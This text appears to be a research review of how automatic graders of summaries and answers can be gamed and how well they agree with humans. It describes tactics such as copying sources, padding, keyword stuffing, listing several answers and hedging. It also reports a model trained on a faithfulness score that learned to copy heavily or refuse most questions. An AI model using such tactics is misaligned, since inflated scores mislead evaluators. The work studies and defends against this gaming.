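UniEval asks a trained model whether a summary is coherent, consistent with the article, fluent and relevant. He et al. concede that a copied article arguably has all four qualities. None of the questions is about brevity, so the overall score is misleading.

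Translation metrics had a similar gap. COMET-QE, which judges a translation without a reference, scored untranslated German sentences higher (0.126) than human translations into English (0.114) because it does not check what language the answer is in. He et al. recommend simple checks for contests, such as rejecting answers that are too similar to the source or have an unexpected length or language.

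*SEMQA*, by Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), contains the clearest demonstration that recall alone rewards pasting. Their task has several source passages per question, and a good answer quotes the relevant facts from each and joins them with a few words of the writer's own. The main measures are ROUGE-L against human answers, the F1 of the quoted passages, and recall of the short answers that people had identified. To check whether anyone could trick these measures, Schuster and colleagues pasted the first few sentences of every source and compared the results with those of language models:

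| Answer | Recall of short answers | F1 of quotations | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence of each source | 39.99 | 30.01 | 29.58 |
| First two sentences | 60.36 | 32.74 | 34.32 |
| First three sentences | 77.44 | 34.96 | 33.69 |
| First four sentences | 88.55 | 33.45 | 31.52 |
| First five sentences | 93.55 | 31.96 | 29.87 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn, shown five examples | 88.87 | 68.28 | 64.13 |
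| Flan-T5 XXL, trained on the task | 93.68 | 84.20 | 73.36 |

Pasting four sentences from each source nearly matched the recall of PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, and pasting five nearly matched that of the trained model. The other two measures revealed the trick because they also depend on how much unwanted text an answer contains. Like Answer B, this baseline copied text without choosing what to include. A program that chose the right passages to quote would deserve a high score, because that is what the task asks for.

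### Language-model graders

A language model can judge meaning, so copied wording should be less likely to raise the score it gives. *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summarizing computer incident logs, tested this with 90 reference summaries. A model rephrased each one without changing its meaning. The test also used versions that kept the structure and most of the words but changed the meaning. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6, graded both kinds against the originals, giving the faithful rephrasings 0.99 on average and the altered near-copies 0.17. A word-matching grader would have scored the near-copies higher, as ROUGE did with the false sentence about a reservoir at 91 per cent of capacity.

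In this test, the graders did not reward familiar wording when the content was wrong. Accurate copying can still raise a score because the pasted sentences have the right content. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of copying with a faithfulness score, the share of an answer's sentences that its source passages support, as judged by small language models called checkers. This score does not measure how many listed facts an answer covers, but copying raises it for the same reason.

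Pham and colleagues sampled answers from four models and found that the checker rejected sentences the models wrote themselves 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as sentences they copied. Human labels on another set of answers showed the same pattern. People found that the source did not support 12.2 per cent of self-written sentences, against 1.9 per cent of copied ones. The score can then be written as follows:

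score = s + c × (k − s)

According to the human figures, the source supports 87.8% of the sentences a model writes itself and 98.1% of the sentences it copies. An answer with no copied sentences therefore scores 0.88 on average, one that is half copied scores 0.93, and one that is entirely copied scores 0.98. Copying raises the score even though the model's own writing is no more reliable than before.

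Pham and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on this score, which rose from 87.1 to 98.9. The share of copied words went from 38.8 to 72.8 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The answers' score for containing the expected short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A penalty for copying cut the copied share to 11.8 per cent, but the model then declined to answer 64.5 per cent of the questions. Many of its remaining sentences were uninformative, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

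The sentence-by-sentence score rose, but two language models that compared whole answers did not prefer those of any model trained on the plain score, or with the usual defences, to the untrained model's. Results improved when Pham and colleagues gave credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself and that went beyond the question. The models then made fewer unsupported claims of their own, and the judges rated their answers about as good as the untrained model's.

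Another defence is to check whether an answer does what the user asked. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models by how well they base long answers on a given document, warns that a model can game a factuality score by ignoring the request. Three language models therefore first judge whether each answer is eligible, and ineligible answers count as inaccurate. Answer C might fail such a check because it recommends nothing. But the check is meant to remove only the worst responses, so an answer is disqualified only if all three judges reject it, and one lenient judge would be enough to let Answer C through.

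None of these experiments had a language model check an unaltered copy of a source against a list of facts taken from it. The copy would probably get full marks, and each match would be correct, because the copied sentences contain the facts. So a better matcher would not solve this problem.

### When copying is right

Some readers want the source's own words. Someone checking a medical dose or a legal condition may prefer a quotation because a paraphrase could have changed the meaning. Schuster and colleagues designed their task around this advantage. In a user study, they compared answers containing marked quotations to answers that cited sources but were in the model's own words. Raters checked the quoted answers more than twice as fast per word, and found them more correct and their citations more helpful. The quoted answers were slightly less fluent, though quoted answers written by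 people were almost perfectly fluent.

Quotation still needs a limit. Schuster and colleagues point out that a system told to cover everything and quote as much as possible would join all the passages together, while a system told only to be brief would give an empty answer. They asked writers to quote names and key facts and to use their own words where that read better.

Like Pham and colleagues, *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) finds that answers with more copied text contain fewer unsupported claims. It therefore trains a model to copy more. With only 365 training examples, the method improved results by 12.2 to 24.5 per cent on FaithEval, a test of whether models keep to the text they are given.

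The two papers disagree about the value of copied sentences. If the reader needs accurate information and the source is reliable, copying is an easy way to avoid errors. But if the aim is to find out whether a model can explain or combine sources accurately, copied sentences are poor evidence, because their accuracy comes from the source. A teacher marking a summary has the second aim, as does anyone asking what the town should do next if the article does not already contain a recommendation.

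Teneva (2023) argues in *The Extractive-Abstractive Axis* that answers borrowing a lot of text without attribution carry a higher risk of copyright infringement. She also notes that in summarization research, more factual summaries tend to borrow more, so accuracy may require some copying.

### Measuring how much an answer copies

A simple way for a grader to detect copying is to measure the *longest shared span*, the longest run of consecutive words that appears in both the answer and the source. Another is to measure the share of the answer that lies in shared spans above a minimum length. Pham and colleagues use this second measure, and call a sentence copied if a large enough part of it consists of such spans.

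Suppose the article states the ten facts in the same words as the list, and Answer A shares no other phrases with the article. The longest shared span is then "15 per cent in the first month", at seven words. If a span must have at least five words to count, four spans do, including that one and "a quarter of the treated water". Together they make up 23 of Answer A's 90 words, or 26 per cent. If the minimum is eight words, the share is zero. Answers B and C score 100 per cent with either minimum.

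Answer A is not a copy, and there are few other natural ways to say that a quarter of the treated water is lost. Numbers, names, technical terms and set phrases produce false positives like this, and matching shorter units of text produces more of them. Krishna and colleagues found that their system's answers shared 38.8 per cent of their single words with randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, but only 3.9 per cent of their word pairs. When they gave the system random passages in place of the relevant ones, its answers still shared 51.2 per cent of their words with the relevant passages, which it had not been given.

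A longer minimum for the matching span avoids most of these errors but is easier to evade. Someone who pastes a paragraph and changes every sixth word leaves no shared span longer than five words, so a minimum of eight words would miss the copying. LSA would still rate the two texts as very similar, but it could also flag an honest paraphrase. Kintsch and colleagues saw a related error in Summary Street's repetition check, which sometimes flagged sentences that shared several words but meant different things.

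The right threshold also depends on whose interests the measure serves. Teneva notes that nobody had tested whether the usual overlap measures agree with what the owners of a text regard as copying. She proposes asking annotators, including legal experts, to judge whether the similarity is acceptable and whether borrowed passages are properly credited. A span count gives the same result for a credited quotation and an uncredited one, so it cannot show whether the credit is proper.

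## Padding, keywords and hedged answers

A writer who has no source to copy can still raise a score by adding text: repeating what the answer already contains, borrowing words from the question, listing extra facts in the hope that some are on the grader's list, or giving several answers where the question asks for one. Repetition and borrowed words work mainly on programs that score wording or length, since a matcher that judges meaning credits a fact only once. Extra facts and multiple answers can work on any grader that checks whether an item is present, because the right item is there.

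### A padded answer

Suppose the writer of Answer A half remembers the rest of the newspaper article and adds ten sentences to produce Answer D. One reports that a well closed and another gives the fine for breaking the ban, and both facts are on the list. Three falsely claim that the mayor resigned over the shortage, that the town closed its swimming pool and that the next town has its own ban. The other five give true details from the article that are not on the list, such as the year the town built the reservoir.

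Answer D contains eight of the ten listed facts, so recall rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Seven of its 15 sentences carry a listed fact, so sentence precision falls from 1.0 to 7/15 = 0.47:

F1 = 2 × 0.47 × 0.8 / (0.47 + 0.8) = 0.59

Answer A's F1 was 0.75, so the padding doesn't help under this measure. But replacing the false statements with three more true details would leave both recall and F1 unchanged, because neither score depends on whether those statements are true.

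Other graders would rank the two answers differently. The table assumes that the added sentences average 80 non-space characters and that every sentence cites the article.

| Score | Answer A | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| F1 with sentence precision | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| F in NIST's 2003 formula | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| F1 in Auto-ARGUE | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Rubric | 0.86 | 1.0 |

Under NIST's formula, Answer D gains the closed well, the only vital fact missing from Answer A, and the penalty for 1,217 characters hardly matters. Auto-ARGUE lowers Answer D's score for the falsehoods because the article doesn't support them. Answer D would score 0.89 without them, but it still beats Answer A with them. The rubric gives Answer D full marks. The well earns it two more points, and the falsehoods lose it none because the rubric covers only false causes of the shortage, and none of the false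 sentences gives a cause.

With recall alone, a wrong guess doesn't lower the score. With F1, adding one sentence to Answer A raises its score from 0.75 to 0.82 if the sentence contains a new listed fact and lowers it to 0.70 if it doesn't. Guessing therefore raises the score on average when the chance of adding a new listed fact is above about 42 per cent. Answer D's guesses fell below that threshold, with two in ten adding one.

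### Measuring the gain from padding

Some of Answer D's extra recall may be deserved, since a reader might want to know about the well. To measure gaming alone, researchers can add material that could not improve any answer. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed this kind of test for programs that mark students' written answers. They argued that test organisations should know how easily a scoring engine can be gamed before using it. High agreement with human markers does not show that an engine is hard to game, because the human-marked answers may contain few attempts at gaming.

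The test has four steps:

1. Collect real student responses to a question and have the engine score them.
2. Change every response in the same way, for example by adding a second copy of its text.
3. Have the engine score the changed responses.
4. Subtract each response's original score from its new score and average the differences.

The result is the *score lift*:

score lift = sum of (score of changed response − score of original response) / number of responses

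If three responses score 1, 2 and 2 points, and each scores 2 after its text is doubled, the lift is 1/3, or about 0.33. A second copy of the same text adds no content, so the student has not earned any of the increase, and nobody has to mark the changed responses by hand.

Higgins and Heilman tried the method on open-source engines from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a public contest in automatic marking. A patent that the US testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS) applied for in 2014 gives detailed settings and results. In it, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, describe tests of three engines, which they label JZ, LT and XC, on ten questions. They changed the responses in three ways:

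- repeating the whole response zero, one or two extra times
- adding 0, 15 or 30 words from the question
- adding 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 or 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary

They applied these changes separately and together, which allows 54 combinations per question, including the unchanged response. For each engine and question, they reported the combination with the highest average lift.

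JZ was the weakest engine. Two extra copies of the response raised its scores by 0.18 points on average, more than on the other two engines. Adding random words from the question raised scores on all three engines, again most on JZ. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised JZ's average by more than a full point. The patent doesn't state the marking scale for these questions, so it is hard to say what share of the marks a point represents.

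The gains from the best combinations are an upper estimate of what a student could achieve with these tricks, because Higgins and colleagues found these combinations by trying many on the engine. A student in an examination cannot do that, but a coaching company with access to the engine could, and could then teach students the best combinations. The patent suggests flagging any response more than four standard deviations longer than average, or giving it a low or zero score. This would catch someone who pastes the same essay many times, but might miss a response with only thirty added words.

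Repetition has fooled an automated essay scorer. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest, reported in 2002, in which 27 specialists and non-specialists wrote essays intended to mislead ETS's e-rater program. The winner repeated one paragraph 37 times.

Parekh and colleagues tested two neural networks trained to predict human marks for school essays. They estimated how much each word contributed to an essay's score, then rebuilt the essays from the most important words alone. On average, one network scored the rebuilt essay within a point of the original when it kept 31 per cent of the words, and the other needed about 51 per cent. The shortened essays were ungrammatical. Adding a false statement could also raise a score. When a falsehood was inserted at the start of one essay, its score rose from 24 to 25 out of 30 on the first network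 but stayed at 18 on the second. These networks scored vocabulary more than meaning, so their failures are weak evidence about a language model that compares an answer with a list of facts.

### Several answers at once

A student who cannot choose between two diagnoses can write down both. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests this tactic on ACTA, a program that marks short answers to medical examination questions as correct or incorrect. For each new answer, ACTA finds the most similar answer that people have already marked and copies its mark if the similarity is above a set threshold.

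The researchers had 36,735 real answers to 71 questions. One question describes a young man with tingling in his fingers and toes, increasing weakness and no reflexes, and the correct diagnosis is Guillain-Barré syndrome. The researchers also simulated what students might write if they didn't know the answer. Some simulated answers were random words from the description of the patient, and others were ChatGPT summaries of the case. A third group combined the correct diagnosis with plausible wrong ones, and the examination's rules count such answers as incorrect.

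ACTA's marks agreed closely with the human marks on real answers, with an F1 of 0.98, but it accepted 43.5 per cent of the answers that combined right and wrong diagnoses. This is probably because an answer containing the correct diagnosis closely resembles a stored correct answer, even if it also contains a wrong one.

To fix this, Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues used *adversarial training*: they added simulated gaming answers, marked as incorrect, to the examples from which ACTA learns. In one experiment, the training data included all three tactics. In another, they trained on two tactics and tested on the third, to see whether ACTA could resist a tactic it had not met. They also asked GPT-4 to mark 100 answers of each kind, giving it the question but no list of correct answers. The table shows the percentage of gaming answers that each system wrongly accepted:

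| Tactic | ACTA, no extra training | Trained on all three tactics | Trained on the other two | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 11 |
| Summary of the case | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Right and wrong diagnoses together | 43.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 1 |

Training ACTA on all three tactics (summaries, mixed diagnoses and words from the question) greatly reduced the errors, and its F1 on real answers remained high. Training on only two of the tactics also helped against the third when it was summaries or mixed diagnoses, but not when it was words from the question.

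GPT-4 had the opposite weakness. It accepted only one of the 100 mixed answers but 11 of the 100 made of words from the question. Its written explanations suggest that it sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then gave the student credit for it, although the answer contained no useful information. It also accepted "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis" when the correct answer was haemolysis due to a particular enzyme deficiency. With 100 answers per tactic, the difference between one error and three is negligible, but the 11 errors look like a real weakness.

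The researchers also cite a 2025 study in which Peter Baldwin and colleagues tried six tactics on a similar grader. Listing several answers, only one of them correct, succeeded 57 per cent of the time, and the other five tactics succeeded between 6 and 16 per cent of the time. Both studies used simulated answers, so they measure how often a tactic works but not how often students try it.

The same tactic works on a rubric with a presence criterion such as "names Guillain-Barré syndrome". An answer that lists five diseases, including Guillain-Barré, meets the criterion, so a matcher that accepts it is applying the rubric correctly. To prevent this, the rubric would have to require the answer to commit to one diagnosis.

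### Vague answers and partial credit

Language models that compare an answer with a single reference answer are harder to fool. Khatore and colleagues had two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answer 3,565 questions from two difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The models first wrote honest answers of three or four sentences. They then wrote versions with one of three tactics:

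- using 10 to 15 sentences
- being vague and including several possible answers when unsure
- putting the correct answer near the start and contradicting it near the end

Four models acted as matchers. Each matcher either gave a yes/no verdict or awarded partial credit between 0 and 1.

With yes/no marking, honest answers scored higher on average than gamed ones in nearly every comparison. The main exception was Gemma-2-2B, the smallest matcher, which was so lenient on GPQA Diamond that it sometimes marked a whole group of answers correct. The long answers also tended to score lower than the short honest ones. Vagueness can backfire, as in a question about the light that lithium ions emit. The honest answer gave the wavelengths as one-ninth of those of hydrogen. The vague answer described them as shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", but omitted the required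 fraction.

Partial credit made gaming easier. On GPQA Diamond, a vague answer with several possibilities scored higher than the honest answer to the same question in 13 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the models and the type of question. With yes/no marking, the figure was at most 9.4 per cent. Part of this gap arises because Khatore and colleagues counted any increase under partial credit as a success, even from 0.3 to 0.4, whereas a yes/no attack had to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

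The averages are a better guide to whether vague answers help, and they depended on the model. With partial credit, vagueness lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average score with every matcher. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average in seven of eight comparisons, though never by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hedging may help a weaker model more because it has fewer correct answers to spoil.

Khatore and colleagues used the same instructions for every question and did not adjust them in response to the matchers' scores, so a more determined attempt might do better. Their tactics also differ from the padding in Answer D. A vague answer loses a clear statement that a matcher would have accepted, while Answer D keeps everything in Answer A and adds to it. Grading against a list of ten facts also gives an answer ten chances of credit, while grading against a single reference answer gives it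 one.

### Do longer answers score higher?

In most recent comparisons of language models, longer answers earn higher rubric scores, but researchers disagree about why. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied medical answers graded by language models. It compared answers to the same question that were scored by the same grader, and controlled for which model wrote each one. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average in one set of questions, and up to three places higher in a set of longer conversations. These were ordinary answers, so the longer ones may simply have been better.

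In a study of Taiwanese examination answers, Lin also found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 for the six graders. But answers by Claude Sonnet 5 were about 2.3 times as long as those by GPT-5.6 Luna, and the two models' average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks. With both models set to reason at length, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and Sonnet's 538, and Luna scored 0.055 higher. Lin concludes that the graders rewarded answers for the criteria they met. An answer that meets more criteria usually needs more words, so length and score rise together even if the graders don't reward length.

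Length and score are also more weakly linked in two other kinds of grading. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for image descriptions, found no significant correlation between length and score for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.08) and a weak one for Kimi K2.6 (0.17). In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), essay length had a correlation of 0.47 with the marks given by Llama-3.1-70B, weaker than its correlation with human marks. The paper suggests that people confuse length with quality more than this model does.

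These findings are compatible if longer answers score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Only new points, not repeated ones, could then raise the score. Longer reports don't always cover more, however. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, by a team from RMIT University in Melbourne, describes seven systems from the TREC 2026 contest for cited reports. The system with the longest reports, averaging 937 words, covered fewer listed facts than another that averaged 834.

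### How HealthBench adjusts for length

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and uses physician-written rubrics. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that both can reward longer answers. It says that extra detail may be useful, but that a long answer also has more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers could raise scores by lengthening answers without making a model safer or more useful.

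OpenAI therefore now reports scores that it has adjusted for length. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how many points each extra stretch of text earned. It then subtracts points at that rate from answers longer than 2,000 characters, and adds points to shorter ones:

adjusted score = score − rate × (length − 2,000) / 500

The rate on a 100-point scale is 2.99 for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. It is 3.92 for the HealthBench Hard subset and 0.20 for the HealthBench Consensus subset, so length matters a lot on some sets of criteria and hardly at all on others.

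The adjustment changed the order of OpenAI's own models on HealthBench:

| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

The length adjustment moved GPT-5.1 from first to last. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters over the limit, and GPT-5.1's answers were 2,222 characters over, so its score fell by 13.3 points. A longer answer stays ahead only if its extra text adds more points than extra text usually does. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers than GPT-5.4 and still led after the adjustment, by 51.8 to 48.1.

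The formula depends only on length, so it deducts the same number of points for a useful paragraph as for filler or a false paragraph of the same length. It can also give short answers too many points. Without a limit, an empty reply would get 12 points on HealthBench. OpenAI estimated the rates from its own models, so they may not suit another company's model that uses its extra words differently.

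Other developers vary in how they use this adjustment. *InclusionMed* (2026), a set of medical tests, uses the adjustment for HealthBench Professional. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates its own rate in a similar way. It also gives a score of zero to any answer with a dangerous error, however short. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean medical model, acknowledges that longer answers tend to meet more criteria, but its main results are unadjusted and the adjusted ones are in an appendix. Readers who compare HealthBench scores from different reports therefore need to check whether the scores are adjusted.

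Developers can also tailor answers to a length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system whose builders sorted its 525 HealthBench Professional answers by length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 on the rubric because they left out required points. The average was 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000, and beyond that the penalty outweighed the gain. The builders told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, cutting introductions and filler but keeping doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. A busy doctor would probably prefer the shorter version, so tailoring answers to the penalty may have improved them as well as the score.

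## How closely coverage scores follow human judgement

Researchers usually justify a coverage grader by showing that its scores agree with those of human judges. The agreement is often strong when scores are averaged over each system's answers and much weaker for single answers. If the judges counted the same facts as the grader, agreement shows that the grader counts reliably, but not that answers with more facts are better.

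### Agreement on single facts

The smallest decision on which to compare a grader with a person is whether an answer contains a particular fact. *Raw agreement* is the share of these decisions on which both chose the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others.

In DRAGUN, a TREC 2025 track, systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers judge whether to trust a news article. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, describe how three assessors researched each of 30 articles on the web and wrote questions that a careful reader should ask, with short answers. One assessor merged the three lists into a rubric and later marked whether each report supported, partly supported, contradicted or left out each short answer.

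Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, do the marking, and its label matched the assessor's 86.7 per cent of the time. But the assessors had chosen "none" in 86.4 per cent of cases, so a program that always output "none" would have matched them almost as often.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

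Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model's raw agreement was 86.7 per cent and its kappa was 0.50, which implies a chance agreement of about 73 per cent, since (0.867 − 0.734)/(1 − 0.734) = 0.50. Kappa can understate agreement when the labels are this unbalanced, so Zhang and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.85. Quoting only one of these three figures can make the same grader look excellent or mediocre.

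In TREC 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the human assessors. Pradeep and colleagues compared the two sets of labels on fact lists that assessors had edited. Assessors marked 35.6 per cent of the facts as fully present, and GPT-4o agreed on two-thirds of those, or 23.8 per cent of all the facts. When GPT-4o gave full credit, the assessor agreed 87 per cent of the time. Most disagreements over full credit were therefore facts that only the assessor accepted.

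### Kendall's tau

Researchers mostly compare rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is calculated from every pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same system ahead, and discordant if they put different systems ahead.

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose people and two automatic graders score four systems:

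| System | Human score | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Four systems make six pairs. Grader X gets only the pair R and S wrong, and Grader Y gets only P and Q wrong, so both have a tau of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. But only Grader X identifies the best system.

This difference matters because developers mostly need to know whether a new system beats the best existing one. Misranking weak systems does little harm, but misranking the best ones can lead developers to discard a real improvement. Tau counts both kinds of mistake equally. With 45 systems, a grader could reverse the order of the best 16, rank all other pairs correctly and still have a tau of 0.76.

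If there are no ties, the share of pairs on which two rankings disagree is (1 − tau)/2. A tau of 0.6 means they disagree on 20 per cent of pairs, and a tau of 0.8 means 10 per cent.

### Why averages hide errors on single answers

A grader can rank whole systems correctly while making many mistakes on individual answers. In this example, each of the grader's scores is 0.2 too high or too low:

| Question | P, human | P, grader | Q, human | Q, grader |
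|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People prefer P's answer to every question. The grader puts Q ahead on questions 2 and 4, so its average tau on single questions is zero. However, its averages for the two systems are exactly right because the errors cancel out.

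Grading errors average out only if scores are too high about as often as they are too low. If a grader scores padded answers 0.2 too high and system Q pads every answer, Q's average will also be 0.2 too high, however many questions there are. Gaming produces this kind of error, so a high tau among systems that did not try to game the grader is weak evidence of how accurately it scores a system that does, such as one that uses UMBRELA, the relevance judge in the grader's own pipeline.

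### TREC 2024: automatic and manual fact counts

AutoNuggetizer uses GPT-4o both to write the lists of facts and to match answers against them. Its largest test compared it with NIST's assessors on 45 runs (sets of answers) from the TREC 2024 RAG track. On 36 questions, the assessors edited a list that GPT-4o had drafted, and on another 20 they wrote the list themselves. The assessor who edited or wrote each list then marked which facts each answer contained, without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

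The table gives the tau between the automatic and human rankings of the 45 runs. All Strict works like Vital Strict but covers every fact on the list.

| What the assessors did | Questions | Vital Strict | All Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited GPT-4o's lists and matched the answers | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| The same, on a subset of the questions | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Wrote the lists and matched the answers | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

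Errors have less chance to cancel when there are fewer questions, which explains part of the drop in the last row. The rest may come from the editing, since Pradeep and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's draft may have anchored the assessors and made their lists more like its own. The higher figures could therefore overstate how well GPT-4o reproduces independent human judgement.

Agreement was much weaker on single questions. Depending on the score and the type of list, the average tau within a question was between 0.36 and 0.54, and tau for all answers to all questions pooled together was between 0.30 and 0.44. For Vital Strict with edited lists, the average within a question was 0.49. Ignoring ties, this means the automatic and human scores ranked two answers to the same question in opposite orders roughly a quarter of the time. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the system is not good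 enough to show what went wrong in individual answers.

Much of the disagreement came from the lists. When GPT-4o used the assessors' edited lists and did only the matching, tau within a question rose from 0.49 to 0.66, and tau over all answers from 0.33 to 0.60. A person's time is therefore probably better spent on the list than on the matching, at least for assessing single answers.

Upadhyay and colleagues saw a similar pattern in TREC 2025 when models judged the relevance of retrieved documents. The models ranked whole systems much as human assessors did, but agreed with them less on individual questions.

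In the 2024 comparison, the human assessors and GPT-4o both judged whether facts were present in an answer, but the assessors did not judge which answer was more useful. Pradeep and colleagues compared GPT-4o with only one assessor per answer, so they could not tell whether it disagreed with people more than people disagree with each other.

### TREC 2025: three tracks

In the DRAGUN study, the model agreed only weakly with the assessors on single facts (kappa 0.50), but its ranking of 26 systems was close to theirs (tau 0.872). In a second task, where systems proposed questions that a reader of an article should investigate, the kappa was 0.47 and the tau was 0.678 for 33 systems.

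Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, compared several automatic graders on DRAGUN and two other TREC 2025 tracks:

| Track | Runs | Questions assessed | What the systems wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGUN | 28 | 30 | Background reports on news articles |
| RAG | 51 | 22 | Answers with citations |
| RAGTIME | 59 | 16 | Long reports with citations |

The researchers wanted short lists that could separate the best systems. They argue that generic questions are too easy, because nearly every strong system answers them and the scores bunch together at the top. Each grader wrote up to 20 questions per topic and used gpt-oss-120b to mark how well an answer dealt with each one, from 0 to 5. The graders differed in where the questions came from:

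- the topic alone
- strong answers that systems had submitted
- pairs of answers in which a language model had preferred one to the other, with questions about what the better answer covered

No source of questions was best on every track. Questions from pairs of answers gave the highest tau on DRAGUN and on one of two measures for the RAG track. Questions written from the topic alone did surprisingly well except on DRAGUN. Dietz and colleagues suggest this may be because the tests are too easy or because their organisers used language models to develop some of the topics. Tau was roughly 0.6 for the worst method and 0.8 for the best, a difference that would halve the number of discordant pairs. These figures cover all the submitted systems, so even the best method might rank the top systems wrongly.

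The questions from pairs of reports could be very specific. For a report on the rising demand for avocados, one question was how many litres of water each fruit needs in Morocco. A question like this can distinguish between two strong reports, but a reader may not need the answer.

On the RAG and DRAGUN measures where questions from pairs worked best, an answer's score was its highest mark on any single question. A system that answered one question perfectly and ignored the other 19 would get full marks. This grader ranked the submitted systems well because systems that answered one question very well usually answered others well too. It would still be very easy to game, and tau does not measure that.

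In the RAGTIME results, agreement also depended heavily on what the human judges assessed. Scores based on the reports' text had a tau of 0.70 with human judgements of how many listed facts a report covered, but −0.01 with human judgements of whether the citations supported the text. Scoring the cited documents instead of the report raised the second tau only to 0.20. A coverage score can therefore agree well with human counts of facts without indicating whether the citations are sound.

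### SummEval and the older summary metrics

An earlier study asked judges to rate the quality of summaries instead of counting facts. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had people rate summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each one from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- coherence, or whether the sentences form a well-organised whole
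- consistency, or whether the summary agrees with the facts in the article
- fluency, or whether each sentence is well written
- relevance, or whether the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest

The researchers compared the experts' ratings with automatic metrics. The table shows system-level tau. CHRF counts shared runs of characters, and METEOR matches words, including synonyms.

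| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CHRF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Most metrics were weakest on coherence, because they compare fragments of text and don't measure how sentences fit together. The metric in the last row measures only how much a summary copies from the article, yet it predicted consistency better than ROUGE-1 did, because a copied sentence rarely contradicts its source.

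Several metrics, including METEOR, CHRF and SummaQA, tended to give their highest scores to *extractive* systems, which build summaries from sentences in the article. SummaQA resembles a modern coverage grader because it checks whether a model can use the summary to fill in names removed from the article. SummaQA and METEOR both scored an extractive system called RNES above BART, which writes its own sentences, but the experts rated BART higher on coherence (4.18 against 3.71) and relevance (4.25 against 4.06). RNES's summaries averaged 100 words and BART's 62, so length may have helped RNES in addition to copying.

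Experts sometimes rated copied summaries highly. They gave a system that copied the first three sentences of each article 4.16 for coherence and 4.14 for relevance, close to the best systems' scores, probably because news articles put the main points first.

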